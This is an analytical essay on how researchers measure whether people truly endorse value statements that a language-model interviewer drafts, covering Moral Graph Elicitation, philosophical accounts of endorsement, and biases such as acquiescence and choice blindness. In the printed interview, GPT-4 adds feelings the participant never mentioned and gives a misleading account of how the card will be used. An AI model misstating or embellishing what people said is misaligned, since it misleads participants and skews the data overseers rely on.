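# Measuring whether people endorse the values a language model helps them articulate

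## What does it mean to endorse a value on reflection?

Researchers who want AI systems to respect human values need to find out what those values are, and several groups now use a language model as the interviewer. The model asks a person about choices they have made, then drafts a value statement, which is a short description of what the person cares about in a particular kind of situation. The researchers then ask the person whether the statement is right. People usually say yes, but it is hard to know how strongly that answer indicates that they endorse the value.

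When a person says yes to a value statement that a model helped them write, the yes may be considered endorsement or polite agreement. Considered endorsement is accepting a value as one's own, based on an understanding of it, in a way that would survive comparison with other values, the passage of time and knowledge of how the statement was drafted. Polite agreement is saying yes because someone offered the statement, because it sounds good or because refusing would be awkward, whether or not the value is one's own. The two look identical on a survey form. The same doubt applies to a revised judgment, which is a moral or practical judgment that a person changes during or after a conversation with a model.

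The distinction matters to AI developers because some of them want to base a system's behaviour on what people accept. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, quoted in *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), looks for principles that win "reflective endorsement" from people whose moral beliefs differ widely. Quick agreement with fluent text is a poor proxy for reflective endorsement.

### One session

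*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial of Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure that combines many people's values into a guide for a model's behaviour. The paper includes the full transcript of one interview, in which GPT-4 asked a participant how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

The participant first answered that she should not have an abortion, because life is sacred to God and abortion is murder. The chatbot asked for a personal story. The participant recalled thinking they were pregnant in college. They said they would have had an abortion then and were more concerned about themselves, but had since matured in their faith and changed their mind about being pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what they pay attention to in moments of reflection and change, they mentioned how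 others would feel, how scared and worried they had been, and their failure to think through the full outcome. The chatbot then asked whether consulting the Bible made them more confident and more aligned with their values, and they said it did, in nearly the chatbot's own words.

GPT-4 drafted a values card from this. Each value in this procedure is stated as a card with a title, a summary and a list of what the person attends to when choosing. The title was "Religious Adherence". According to the summary, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and the list included feelings of loyalty and blessing that come from doing so. The participant had written nothing about loyalty or blessing, and the card omitted the feelings of other people, which the participant had mentioned.

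The chatbot asked whether the card reflected "what you value and what you'd like ChatGPT to pay attention to". The participant replied "Yes exactly" but added that the user must be a Christian, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot explained that the card was personal and would not guide conversations with all users, then asked whether the participant was now satisfied with it. The participant said no. The chatbot then asked only about the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant replied "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting their value.

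The participant gave the same unchanged card a yes, a no and a conditional yes. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading. Klingefjord and colleagues collected cards to pool them, and they report that this participant's value went into a branch of the shared graph about religiosity. The final yes was therefore based partly on a misunderstanding of what the card was for.

### Three meanings of yes

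The chatbot's question ran together matters that a survey could separate. A yes to a value statement can mean at least the following, and a researcher could write an item for each:

- "This describes me." *When you last faced a choice like this, how much did you attend to the things on this list?*
- "I approve of being guided by this." *The next time you face such a choice, do you want these considerations to decide it?*
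- "An AI system may act on this." *May an AI system use this statement when it answers you? When it answers other people?*

A card can accurately describe what influences a person without the person approving of it. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes someone raised to think that divorce should be avoided in all cases. They no longer see any justification for staying married, but the aversion persists. If an interviewer asked what weighs on them when they think of leaving, they would answer honestly, and the interviewer could draft an accurate card from the answer. The person would recognise the card but would not want to live by it. At least as often, people approve of a card that describes little of how they act. A parent who shouts at home most evenings, for example, may warmly approve of a card about patience.

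Endorsing a value is also different from permitting a model to act on it. The participant in the session approves of religious adherence for Christians but refuses to have ChatGPT promote it to anyone else. Someone without that objection might still want different things from a person and a machine. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the ideal role of an AI system may differ from that of a human in settings such as therapy, yet they ask people which values they themselves would use in responding, although a language model will use them. For example, a therapist might value drawing on her own grief with a patient but not want a chatbot to pretend to have any.

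The study by Yun and colleagues shows that judging a description favourably can be very different from giving permission. Twenty people texted a chatbot over a month, writing an average of about 159 messages each. They then spent two hours judging how well an AI system could extract their values from the chats, answer questions as they would, and explain its reasoning. Thirteen ended up convinced that AI can understand human values, but the sample was small and their verdict was on AI in general, so we can conclude little from it about any one person's statement. The researchers warned about systems that use an appearance of understanding to deceive or misdirect people. They also found that participants accepted the AI's imitation of them most readily when it matched how strongly they would say something, so a system can evidently get the content of someone's values right and still express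 them more strongly than that person would.

### What makes an attitude one's own

Philosophers have studied approval more than the other two meanings, mostly while writing about free will and autonomy. Their accounts disagree, so a survey item that suits one account can miss something essential to another.

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some desire. He used "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. A questionnaire can easily miss the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can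 understand his patients better, but who does not want the craving to make him take it. If asked "Would you like to care about this?", he would say yes, but his answer would not show that he wants the desire to guide his actions.

Frankfurt compares two addicts. One wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, though it never does. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should win. A wanton can be intelligent and reason well about how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether his wants are desirable. Researchers who follow this account would have to name two competing motives, such as honesty and keeping the peace, and ask which one the person wants to prevail when they conflict. They would also need an answer option for people who don't care which one prevails. An ordinary agreement scale can't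 distinguish the wanton from someone who endorses honesty, because he can sincerely agree that honesty is one of his motives.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Frankfurt's theory was about free will, and writers on autonomy adopted it later. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon reread Frankfurt's articles, which span twenty-five years, and saw the emphasis shift from whether a person owns their desires to whether they identify with them wholeheartedly. A study built on the later version would ask about reservations, and would count "yes but only with fellow Christians" as a useful answer, which a tick-box could not record.

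Watson thought that the appeal to higher orders fails because a second-order volition is just another desire, with no special authority over the desires it conflicts with. A person could be a wanton about their second-order volitions too. Frankfurt had replied that a decisive commitment ends the regress, but Watson called this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to go on asking. Watson instead distinguished desiring a thing from valuing it, which means judging it good. A squash player in the middle of a humiliating defeat wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he places no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson took a person's values to be the principles and ends that they would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good and defensible life.

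A description of what someone wants does not show whether they want it because they judge it to be good, so researchers cannot distinguish valuing from desiring by content alone. Two people could truthfully say that the same card describes them, one out of conviction and the other only because of their upbringing. Neither moral vocabulary nor guilt helps to tell them apart, because people also use evaluative language for attitudes they merely absorbed and feel guilty when they go against them. The researcher has to ask why the person attends to the things on the card and whether they would defend doing so.

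Timing also matters. Watson noticed that some desires change a person's evaluations only while they last. Before and after, the person judges differently, and regrets the lapse once calm. Watson mentions drugs and alcohol as conditions with a similar effect. Twenty minutes of sympathetic attention from a chatbot is a milder influence but could plausibly work the same way, and a rating on the last screen of the interview would be given while any such influence lasts. This is why the definition of considered endorsement includes time. Watson also holds that if a person were never inclined to act on a supposed value in the appropriate circumstances, that would disconfirm the claim that they hold it. So if someone says yes to a statement but never makes choices that reflect it, that should count against the statement.

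Charles Taylor's account also limits which kinds of consideration count as values. Klingefjord and colleagues, who based their values cards on his 1977 essay *What is human agency?*, present values as a language for ranking options by worth, so that one course of action appears noble and another mundane or weak. Their working definition of values is criteria used in choice that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the wish for intimacy expresses something the person wants to honour, because being open is just a requirement for getting dinner.

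To measure what Taylor called strong evaluation, researchers would have to ask people what they would think of themselves if they had chosen otherwise. "I'd have been inconvenienced" and "I'd have let her down" are different answers, but a person could give both choices the same high rating on a 1-to-5 scale of importance. The values card's designers knew this and instructed the chatbot to check that the items were more than instrumental. In the printed session, the chatbot comes closest to doing so when it asks whether consulting the Bible helps the participant feel confident and aligned with their values. But asking whether a practice increases confidence tests whether it is useful, which is nearly the opposite of the intended check.

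The accounts so far look mainly at a person's current attitudes, while John Christman, a philosopher of autonomy, focuses on how those attitudes arose. Roughly, on his account, an attitude is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how they came to have it, provided that nothing distorted the reflection. Feeling alienated from an attitude means wanting to disown it, not just approving of it weakly. The test fits the common idea of autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as living by motives that one takes as one's own and that do not result from manipulative or distorting forces.

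This account is the most relevant of the four to machine-drafted text, and a study could approximate it by disclosing how the card was written. Researchers would show the participant the card next to the transcript, mark "loyalty" and "blessing" as GPT-4's additions, point out that other people's feelings had been left out, correct what the chatbot had told them about the card's use, and then ask whether they want to keep the card, change it or reject it. A rejection would need careful interpretation, because some people will dislike a sentence simply on hearing that software wrote it, and outside help alone does not make a value foreign. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* makes the point that nobody is the ultimate source of their values, and that autonomy need require only the capacity to assess them critically. It also lists external manipulation of a person's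 deliberation among the things that can interfere with this capacity. A study therefore has to find out whether the person objects merely to where the words came from or to something the interview did to their thinking.

### If the interview makes the value

The value someone states in an interview may not have existed beforehand, in which case there is nothing for the statement to match. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave reason to suspect this in experiments they began publishing in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to price each bet, put the higher price on the riskier one. If both answers had come from a settled preference, they should have ranked the bets in the same order. Researchers who built on this work argue that people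 often construct a preference while answering, partly from whatever the form of the question makes prominent.

Broad values are probably more stable than preferences between bets. Yun and colleagues chose Shalom Schwartz's system of 19 values partly because values at that level stay relatively stable through a person's life. (Schwartz's questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, uses 57 items to score the priority a person gives to each value.) A values card is far more specific. It lists several things to attend to in one kind of situation, and probably few people have such a list in mind before they are interviewed. Watson conceded that an articulate conception of the good is "something of a fiction" for most people, though he thought everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend. He also observed that people often form values about alternatives they had never desired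 before, and he treated this as a normal part of practical reasoning.

Klingefjord and colleagues draw on both the idea that reflection discovers values and the idea that it constructs them. They argue that cards are somewhat hard to fabricate because people learn what to attend to when following a value only by acting on it regularly, which assumes they have already lived by that value. They also report that participants found the process clarifying and came out with a better idea of what was important to them. Either discovery or construction could explain this report, because seeing an old value clearly and forming a new one would feel much the same, and a survey question about clarity cannot distinguish them.

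Suppose, then, that in some interviews there was no prior value at the level of detail on the card. Accuracy in the strict sense drops out, since there is no original to compare with. Quite a lot remains open to testing:

- Researchers can interview the same person again with a different model or a different opening question and see whether the two statements agree. If they conflict and the person signs both, the signatures show little beyond a willingness to sign.
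- They can offer a foil, a plausible value statement that was not drawn from the participant, and see whether the participant accepts that as well.
- They can ask the participant to apply the statement to a new case and to name a situation in which following it would be a mistake, which is hard to do with a text one has merely nodded at.
- They can set it against the person's other commitments. On Watson's view a person can step back from one set of principles only by standing on another, so a statement judged alone on a screen gets very little scrutiny.
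- They can disclose how it was made, as in Christman's test, and come back later to ask again.

A value that a person formed recently with the help of software could pass all of these tests, and we would then have little reason to deny that it is theirs. Constructing a value during an interview becomes a problem when the resulting statement depends on incidental features of the interview whose influence the person would reject if they noticed it.

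Revised judgments are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can record a participant's answer before the conversation and compare it with the later one. They can then tell whether the answer changed, but not whether the person came to see something or gave way to a fluent partner. The earlier answer may also have been a guess.

### The measures

Researchers most often use the immediate endorsement rating, in which participants score how well the statement represents them right after the interview. This score could be high even for wording that is not the person's own, as studies of choice blindness help explain. In these studies, people fail to notice that someone has replaced their recorded answer with another. In choice among alternatives, researchers show participants their own statement beside foils (alternative statements) and measure discrimination, meaning how much more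 often people accept or choose their own. With ownership questions, researchers ask whether a value feels like the participant's own, which is meant to be distinct from whether the participant agrees with it. Delayed re-endorsement is a second judgment of the same statement after hours, days or weeks. When a judgment has changed, researchers can test whether people know it changed and whether they regard the new one as theirs. Third-party legibility is how well someone else can predict from a value statement what its author would judge or choose.

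## How many people accept a machine-drafted value on the spot?

About nine in ten people do, judging by the best-documented trial. Klingefjord and colleagues took 500 Americans through Moral Graph Elicitation with GPT-4 as the interviewer, and 89.1% said immediately afterwards that they felt well represented. How much weight that figure deserves depends on what the participants had seen and on the wording of the survey questions.

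### From a question to a card

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey respondents, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes.

Each participant first picked one of three situations for ChatGPT to handle: the Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, or a user who wants to know what weapons the January 6th rioters used. Letting people pick a subject they have something to say about probably helps the later ratings.

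The chatbot then looked for what Klingefjord and colleagues call attentional policies, the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. Most people offer rules, goals or slogans instead, so GPT-4 had instructions to look for the reasons behind them. It could ask what the person attends to when choosing by the value they had named, or what good thing a rule is meant to protect. If that failed, it could ask about a time when the person had lived by the value, or about someone they admire and what that person would notice. *OpenAI x DFT* (Edelman and Klingefjord, 2023), the first report on the trial, gives the example of a participant who says that the girl should talk to her local religious leader. The reason behind this rule might be that she ought to have wise mentors who can advise her well.

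After GPT-4 checked for merely instrumental items, a separate prompt turned the remaining list into a card, and the participant could ask for changes until satisfied. The cards are specific enough to split "honesty" into several values. On one sample card, the person looks for doubts about their own evidence, on another for phrasings that others could misread, and on a third for bodily sensations that show whether they mean what they are saying.

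The moral graph has to record when two people hold the same value, so the software kept a pool of existing cards. Before showing the participant a new card drafted by GPT-4, the software searched this pool, out of the participant's sight, for cards whose lists were close in meaning. Another prompt was then used to check whether any of them expressed the same value. The written criteria were strict: both lists had to direct attention to exactly the same things, and the author of either card would have to feel that the other fully captured their concern. If there was a match, the participant saw the existing card instead of their own. Otherwise the new card joined the pool.

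Participants then read three generated stories about people who move from one value to another, voted on whether each person had become wiser, and answered a closing survey.

### The questions behind the figures

The trial produced several percentages around 90, and they answer different questions.

| Figure | What participants did or judged |
|---|---|
| 97% | They got as far as a values card. No rating is involved. |
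| 89.1% | They felt "well represented by the process". The likely survey item is "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" |
| 95% | They saw an existing card in place of their own and judged how well it represented what they cared about. |
| 89% | They saw their value beside two neighbours in the finished graph and judged whether it had ended up in a fair position. |

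The closing survey used a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement.

The 97% is a completion rate that depends on when the chatbot ends the interview. One participant counts as having reached a card, "Religious Adherence", although their final comment on it was "Yes but only with fellow Christians".

The survey item behind the 89.1% is double-barrelled, meaning that it covers two things but allows only one answer. It covers both the card participants had submitted, which was their own, and the values they had voted for, which other people had articulated and a story had presented as an improvement. Someone who admired the values in the stories but found their own card so-so could honestly answer 4, and so could someone who loved their card but voted without much conviction. The item also came after the stories, so any warmth they produced could have influenced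 the answer, and 75.2% of participants did say they had gained respect for the others. Two separate items, with the one about the card placed before the stories, would have avoided these problems and taken only a few more seconds.

Some descriptions of the figures also don't match the survey questions. The body of the paper describes the 89% as people who thought their value ended up in a fair position. An appendix cites the same passage for this figure but describes them as people who endorse the winning value over their own, which is a much stronger claim. Edelman and Klingefjord's summary similarly credits the process with raising respect "across the political divide", although the survey question was about respect for other participants.

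Sampling error is a minor worry by comparison. With 500 respondents, the margin on 89.1% is under three percentage points either way.

The bigger limitation is a ceiling effect, meaning that when nearly everyone answers near the top of a scale, the scale can't separate people whose attitudes differ. One participant may recognise themselves completely in a card, while another finds it a decent summary of the sort of thing they would say, and both can choose 4 or 5. The scoring rule then counts 4 and 5 as the same, so the share of people choosing 5 would have been more informative. A low score can expose a bad interviewer, but a rating like this is much less useful for telling a good interviewer from a very good one, or considered endorsement from polite agreement.

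However, a fair number of participants did not agree with every item. In the same survey, 71% said that the process had clarified their thinking, and 70.3% said that they had learned something about other people's values. Both figures are high, but they are about 18 points below the one for representation.

### Cards first written for someone else

Most participants in this trial probably had their value merged with someone else's. If 97% of the 500 participants reached a card, about 485 did. The final graph contains 85 distinct values, so assuming one card each, some 400 participants, or about four in five, ended up with a value that someone else had articulated first. Similarly, 60 interviews with people who had had or considered an abortion yielded 20 distinct values.

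Yet 95% of those asked felt that the merged card represented them well. The paper doesn't report how many people were asked, and it describes the rating both as immediate and as given after the process. This is still the most interesting immediate rating in the study, because the wording these people approved had not been drafted from their own interviews.

Klingefjord and colleagues take the high acceptance rate as a sign that the merging works, and expect that some adjustments could raise it to 99%. They may be right. People who talk about the same dilemma will often care about the same things, and GPT-4 was prompted to look for cards that the participant would accept. If it judged this well, we should see a high acceptance rate.

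The prompt's predictions that people will accept a card would also usually come true if people accept almost any sympathetic card on the right topic. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how often participants would have accepted a card that the prompt had rejected as a match. The trial did not collect this, though it could have done so easily. The software already had a card drafted from each merged participant's own interview. Showing that card to half of them and the existing card to the other half would have tested whether people rate a card differently when it contains their own words.

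Merging also makes it hard to tell why the "Religious Adherence" card included feelings of loyalty and blessing that the participant had never brought up. GPT-4 may have invented them, but the transcript does not show whether the card was new or came from the pool, so they may have come from another participant.

### Satisfied ideologues

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted a procedure that political campaigns could not easily sway. To test this, they had a language model score how ideological each participant's opening message was, from 1 to 5. They prompted it to look for slogans, strong judgments about how others live, and attempts to persuade the reader. They then sorted participants into three groups (not ideological, slightly ideological and very ideological) and found no correlation between ideology and the groups' average answers to the double-barrelled survey item.

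The most ideological participants were as satisfied with the interview as everyone else. The researchers conclude that it had found something these people really did care about, because they would expect committed partisans to dislike a chatbot that keeps asking what is behind their slogan and then returns something milder. Partisans might see this as a dishonest attempt to convert them. The conclusion fits the researchers' wider argument that people can't easily fabricate a card.

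The same result would appear if the rating barely depended on what the card says. Someone who opens with "abortion is murder", receives a card about consulting trusted mentors and gives it a 4 may have discovered a deeper value, or may have rated it highly because it was pleasant and the survey was almost finished. The lack of a correlation is also weak evidence because the ratings hardly vary, and group averages near the top of the scale have little room to differ. Errors in the model's scoring of ideology would make any real relationship look even weaker.

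The individual case in the paper favours the more sceptical reading. The "Religious Adherence" session opened with the message that scored as most ideological in the abortion scenario. Klingefjord and colleagues present that interview as a success in getting from ideology to values, but the participant never withdrew their objection to the card. The paper does not report the participant's survey answer. If it was a 4 or a 5, it hid a disagreement about the card's main purpose.

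Edelman and Klingefjord report that Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did. They also say that people felt the cards represented what they cared about better than their own first answers had. This comparison with people's unaided writing would be valuable evidence, but they mention it only in passing, without giving the question or the number. People might also have preferred the cards because they were better written, rather than more accurate.

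### The comparison with pol.is

To find out whether 89.1% is high, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two more studies on pol.is, a platform where people submit short comments and vote on one another's. Each had 300 participants, again representative of the US. One repeated Anthropic's 2023 exercise for gathering chatbot rules, with the same question and the first 25 of its starting comments. In the other, participants were asked how ChatGPT should answer the girl considering an abortion, and the 25 starting comments were opening messages from the Moral Graph Elicitation chats. Participants rated Moral Graph Elicitation higher on every question relevant to legitimacy.

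Paid respondents evidently don't give top marks to whatever they have just done, since they rated pol.is lower. But the two procedures differ in almost every respect, so it is hard to say why they rated Moral Graph Elicitation higher. It gave each person a choice of topic and a patient private interview. The pol.is participants voted on strangers' remarks, which in the abortion study were the raw first answers that the interviews are designed to get beyond. Interview participants also wrote comments such as "I'm honored to be part of this process", which suggests that being listened to mattered to them. The comparison supports the claim that people feel better represented by an interview than by a comment board. Finding out whether the card caused the higher ratings would take an experiment in which everyone has the same interview and only the card differs.

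### Ratings from people who were never interviewed

Merged cards went to people who had been discussing the topic with the same chatbot, but Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, collected ratings from people who had contributed nothing to the statements they read. They aimed to reduce many written opinions to a few statements that represent a population proportionally. A later version of the paper reports an August 2024 pilot on abortion policy.

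One hundred US residents answered open questions about abortion and summed up their view in three sentences. GPT-4o drafted candidate statements for clusters of people with similar opinions and predicted how each person would rate them, and an algorithm selected five of the statements. A new sample of 100 then rated those five, mixed with five that GPT-4o had produced by a simpler method, by answering "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?"

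The answer scale is a sensible response to the ceiling problem. Its seven labels are very poorly, poorly, moderately, well, very well, excellently and exceptionally. Fish and colleagues deliberately included more positive labels than negative ones, so that people could distinguish a statement they broadly agree with from one that matches their view in detail. A lukewarm supporter who would tick "agree" on an ordinary scale can choose "well" here, which is only the midpoint.

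Even so, 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally, and only one rated it below "well". On a scale from 0 to 6, assigned statements averaged 5.31, compared with 2.74 for all statements.

The researchers assigned people to statements after the ratings were in, in five groups of twenty, so each person's score is roughly the best of five attempts. If people rated at random, with all seven labels equally likely, and each person were credited with their highest rating, the chance that all five ratings fall below "excellently" would be (5/7)⁵, or about 19%. So about 81% of these random raters would count as excellently or exceptionally represented. Their average top rating would be 5.27, and one or two in a hundred would fall short of "well". Requiring equal groups would lower the ratings slightly, but these figures are very close to the published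 ones.

The real participants did not rate at random. The twenty people matched to the statement that abortion should mostly be illegal were very critical of the three pro-choice statements. In the first sample, GPT-4o read people's written answers and predicted their ratings of statements it had not seen them rate. For pairs of ratings that differed, it predicted the right order 86.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The ratings therefore carry plenty of information about what people think, but that information is in the differences between ratings of different statements, which a headline figure for the best-fitting statement leaves out.

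The ratings also picked up only coarse differences. The three pro-choice statements were so similar that each group rated them about the same. Participants could tell their own side's position from the opposing one, but a rating of "excellently" does not show that one wording suited a participant better than another. Values cards are harder to test this way because an interviewer will rarely offer people a card they oppose. The risk is a card that is nearly right, which a single rating is poor at detecting.

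A more basic problem with online samples is that some answers may not reflect the participant's own views. Fish and colleagues recruited 220 people for the two surveys and excluded nine whose answers seemed to come from a language model, along with four who had made almost no effort. One answer included a notice that the user had reached GPT-4o's free plan limit.

### Since 2024

The Moral Graph Elicitation ratings date from 2023, and human participants do not seem to have provided a second set since. Edelman and Klingefjord had planned a run with 100 scenarios and participants from around the world. A proposal on Manifund, a site for funding research, sets a more demanding standard of legitimacy, under which both the participants and the users of a model trained on the graph should agree that the model works from a fair selection of values. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*,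 a project list from the researchers' own organisation, describes a large "synthetic" moral graph as funded and in progress. "Synthetic" suggests that a model supplies the values. If so, there would be no participants to ask whether the cards describe their own values.

Repeating the study would be useful because Edelman and Klingefjord expected satisfaction to drop once a moral graph had consequences that some people disliked. The 2023 participants rated the process without having used a model trained on its results. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model would probably write more appealing cards, which could raise the ratings without making the cards more accurate.

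Some newer papers measure things that a general approval score misses. A successor to the paper by Fish and colleagues, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), uses a language model to rate how many of a person's specific details a statement contains, from 1 for entirely general to 6 for exhaustive. People could strongly approve of a statement that scores 1, so this rating would flag some of the vague texts that people accept easily. It can't show endorsement, because the person has no part in the rating. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) used a role-playing game about privacy, from which a model inferred each participant's moral outlook. A few days later, the researchers compared the model's predictions with the participants' answers to ten yes-or-no questions.

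In January 2026, Yun and colleagues also asked for an immediate judgment, but had participants compare two charts of their own values without knowing the source of either. One chart came from their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, and the other from a language model's reading of their month of chats. 75% of participants thought the questionnaire chart represented them better, and 25% thought the model's did. These percentages are rough because the study had only twenty people. But politeness can't explain the choices, because participants had to prefer one chart over the other and didn't know which would please the researchers.

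The comparison also revealed errors that a single rating could easily miss. The model rated one participant 2 out of 6 for caring whether his country is secure and stable, but he had rated himself 5. Yun and colleagues call this an error "inferred from silence" because the model took the lack of evidence in the chats to mean that he didn't care.

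## Why might people accept wording that is not theirs?

Many participants in the Moral Graph Elicitation trial who accepted a card first written for someone else probably did share that person's value. But people also agree with statements for reasons that have little to do with the content. Psychologists have studied four such reasons that could raise a values card's ratings: a habit of agreeing, politeness towards whoever is asking, a liking for flattering general descriptions, and choice blindness, which is the failure to notice that one's own answer has been replaced.

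### A habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) by splitting an American sample into random halves. In one half, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In the other, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If everyone had answered consistently, the two figures could not have added up to much more than 100%. They add up to 117%, so at least about one person in six would have agreed with both statements.

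Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, would show up in endorsement data as high agreement with both a statement and its opposite. The survey in the Moral Graph Elicitation trial can't reveal this, because all the items it reported were worded so that agreement favoured the procedure. Participants did not agree with everything, but mild acquiescence could still have raised all the figures by several points.

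### Politeness towards the interviewer

Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney, in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), had a computer teach people some facts, test them and then display a favourable assessment of its own teaching. Participants rated the computer's performance on the same machine, on a second machine or on paper. Those who used the same machine gave higher and less varied ratings, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks. The participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

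The effect may have faded since. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that people no longer treated desktop computers this way, which she took as a sign that the effect depends on a technology being new. It is unclear whether the effect applies to chatbots. A program that has just responded sympathetically to someone's story about a pregnancy scare gives much stronger social cues than a quiz on a 1990s screen. But many people now use chatbots every day, so the novelty that the effect may depend on has gone.

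If politeness matters, ratings should be higher and closer together when the same system drafts the card and asks about it. One system did both in the printed "Religious Adherence" interview.

### Praise that suits nearly everyone

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving 39 of his students a personality test and, a week later, a sketch supposedly based on their individual results. Every student received the same sketch, which Forer had put together mostly from an astrology book. It included the statement that the reader had a great deal of unused capacity. The students rated the sketch's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

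The effect is stronger when people believe the text was tailored to them. In a later experiment by C. R. Snyder, people rated the same horoscope as more accurate if they thought it was based on their exact date of birth. Someone who has spent 15 minutes telling a chatbot about their life has much better reason to believe the resulting text is about them, and this belief alone could raise their rating.

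Values cards are more specific than horoscopes, which makes them less vulnerable to the Forer effect. Many people would not recognise themselves in the sample card about bodily sensations, for example. But nearly every card describes something admirable, and few people would deny wanting a frightened girl to have wise mentors. If the Forer effect is at work, participants will accept cards written for other people almost as readily as their own, and they will accept the most general cards most often.

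### Defending an answer one did not give

People can also fail to notice that a text conflicts with what they said a few minutes earlier. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when counting those they later claimed to have noticed. They noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but overall the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

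Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fit their original choice instead, such as a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. When asked, 84% of those who had missed every swap thought they would notice if someone switched the photographs in an experiment like this.

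Moral opinions might be harder to swap than a preference between two strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a paper questionnaire that changed after people had filled it in. They recruited 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated current issues in Sweden, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to combat terrorism. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning beside the ratings they had just given. The experimenter then asked them to read aloud and explain three of their answers,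 two of which had been reversed.

Participants spotted about 41% of the reversals at the time. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked. The unnoticed changes were large, averaging 4.4 points. Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts and judged each speaker's position. Their judgments correlated at 0.71 with the reversed ratings and at 0.59 with unaltered ones, so participants argued for the reversed answers at least as recognisably as for their real ones.

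Participants were more likely to notice a reversal the further their rating was from neutral, but they still missed 31.4% of reversals when their rating was at either end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no more likely to notice than anyone else, so researchers can't identify who is most likely to miss a reversal by asking people how strong their convictions are.

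Hall and colleagues suggest that moral attitudes may be more flexible than we assume. They are reluctant to conclude that participants who missed a reversal of their answers had no real opinion, because that would mean about half the Swedish population has no opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They are also reluctant to blame the rating scale, since participants argued so convincingly for the reversed answers. For value statements, it is enough to draw the weaker conclusion that someone who defends the reverse of their own answer within minutes is not comparing the text in front of them with a settled view. If they had rated the text at that moment, the rating would have measured how well they could make sense of it.

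The effect has also been found without sleight of hand and outside Swedish politics. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) surveyed people online before a presidential election in Argentina. They altered 4,848 answers, showed each one to the participant as their own, and asked whether they wanted to change it. In 55% of cases, people left the altered answer as it was. The alterations were fairly mild, because the software always placed the new answer just across the midpoint of the scale. Participants also reported less confidence in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they left the altered answers unchanged. Asking about confidence alongside the endorsement rating might therefore pick up some misfit that people don't report.

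### Swapped AI text

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to chatbot replies, which are closer to machine-drafted value statements. Developers train chatbots partly on the choices of paid annotators, who read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific to do this for 20 pairs each. After half of the choices, they had to justify their pick on a page that showed one reply, labelled as the one they had selected, but in four cases the page showed the reply they had rejected.

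The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, with a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2%. That interval assumes the 200 trials are independent, but each person contributed four. Thirty-nine people missed all four of their swaps, so the 18 objections came from only 11 annotators. Because the objections are clustered this way, the interval is too narrow.

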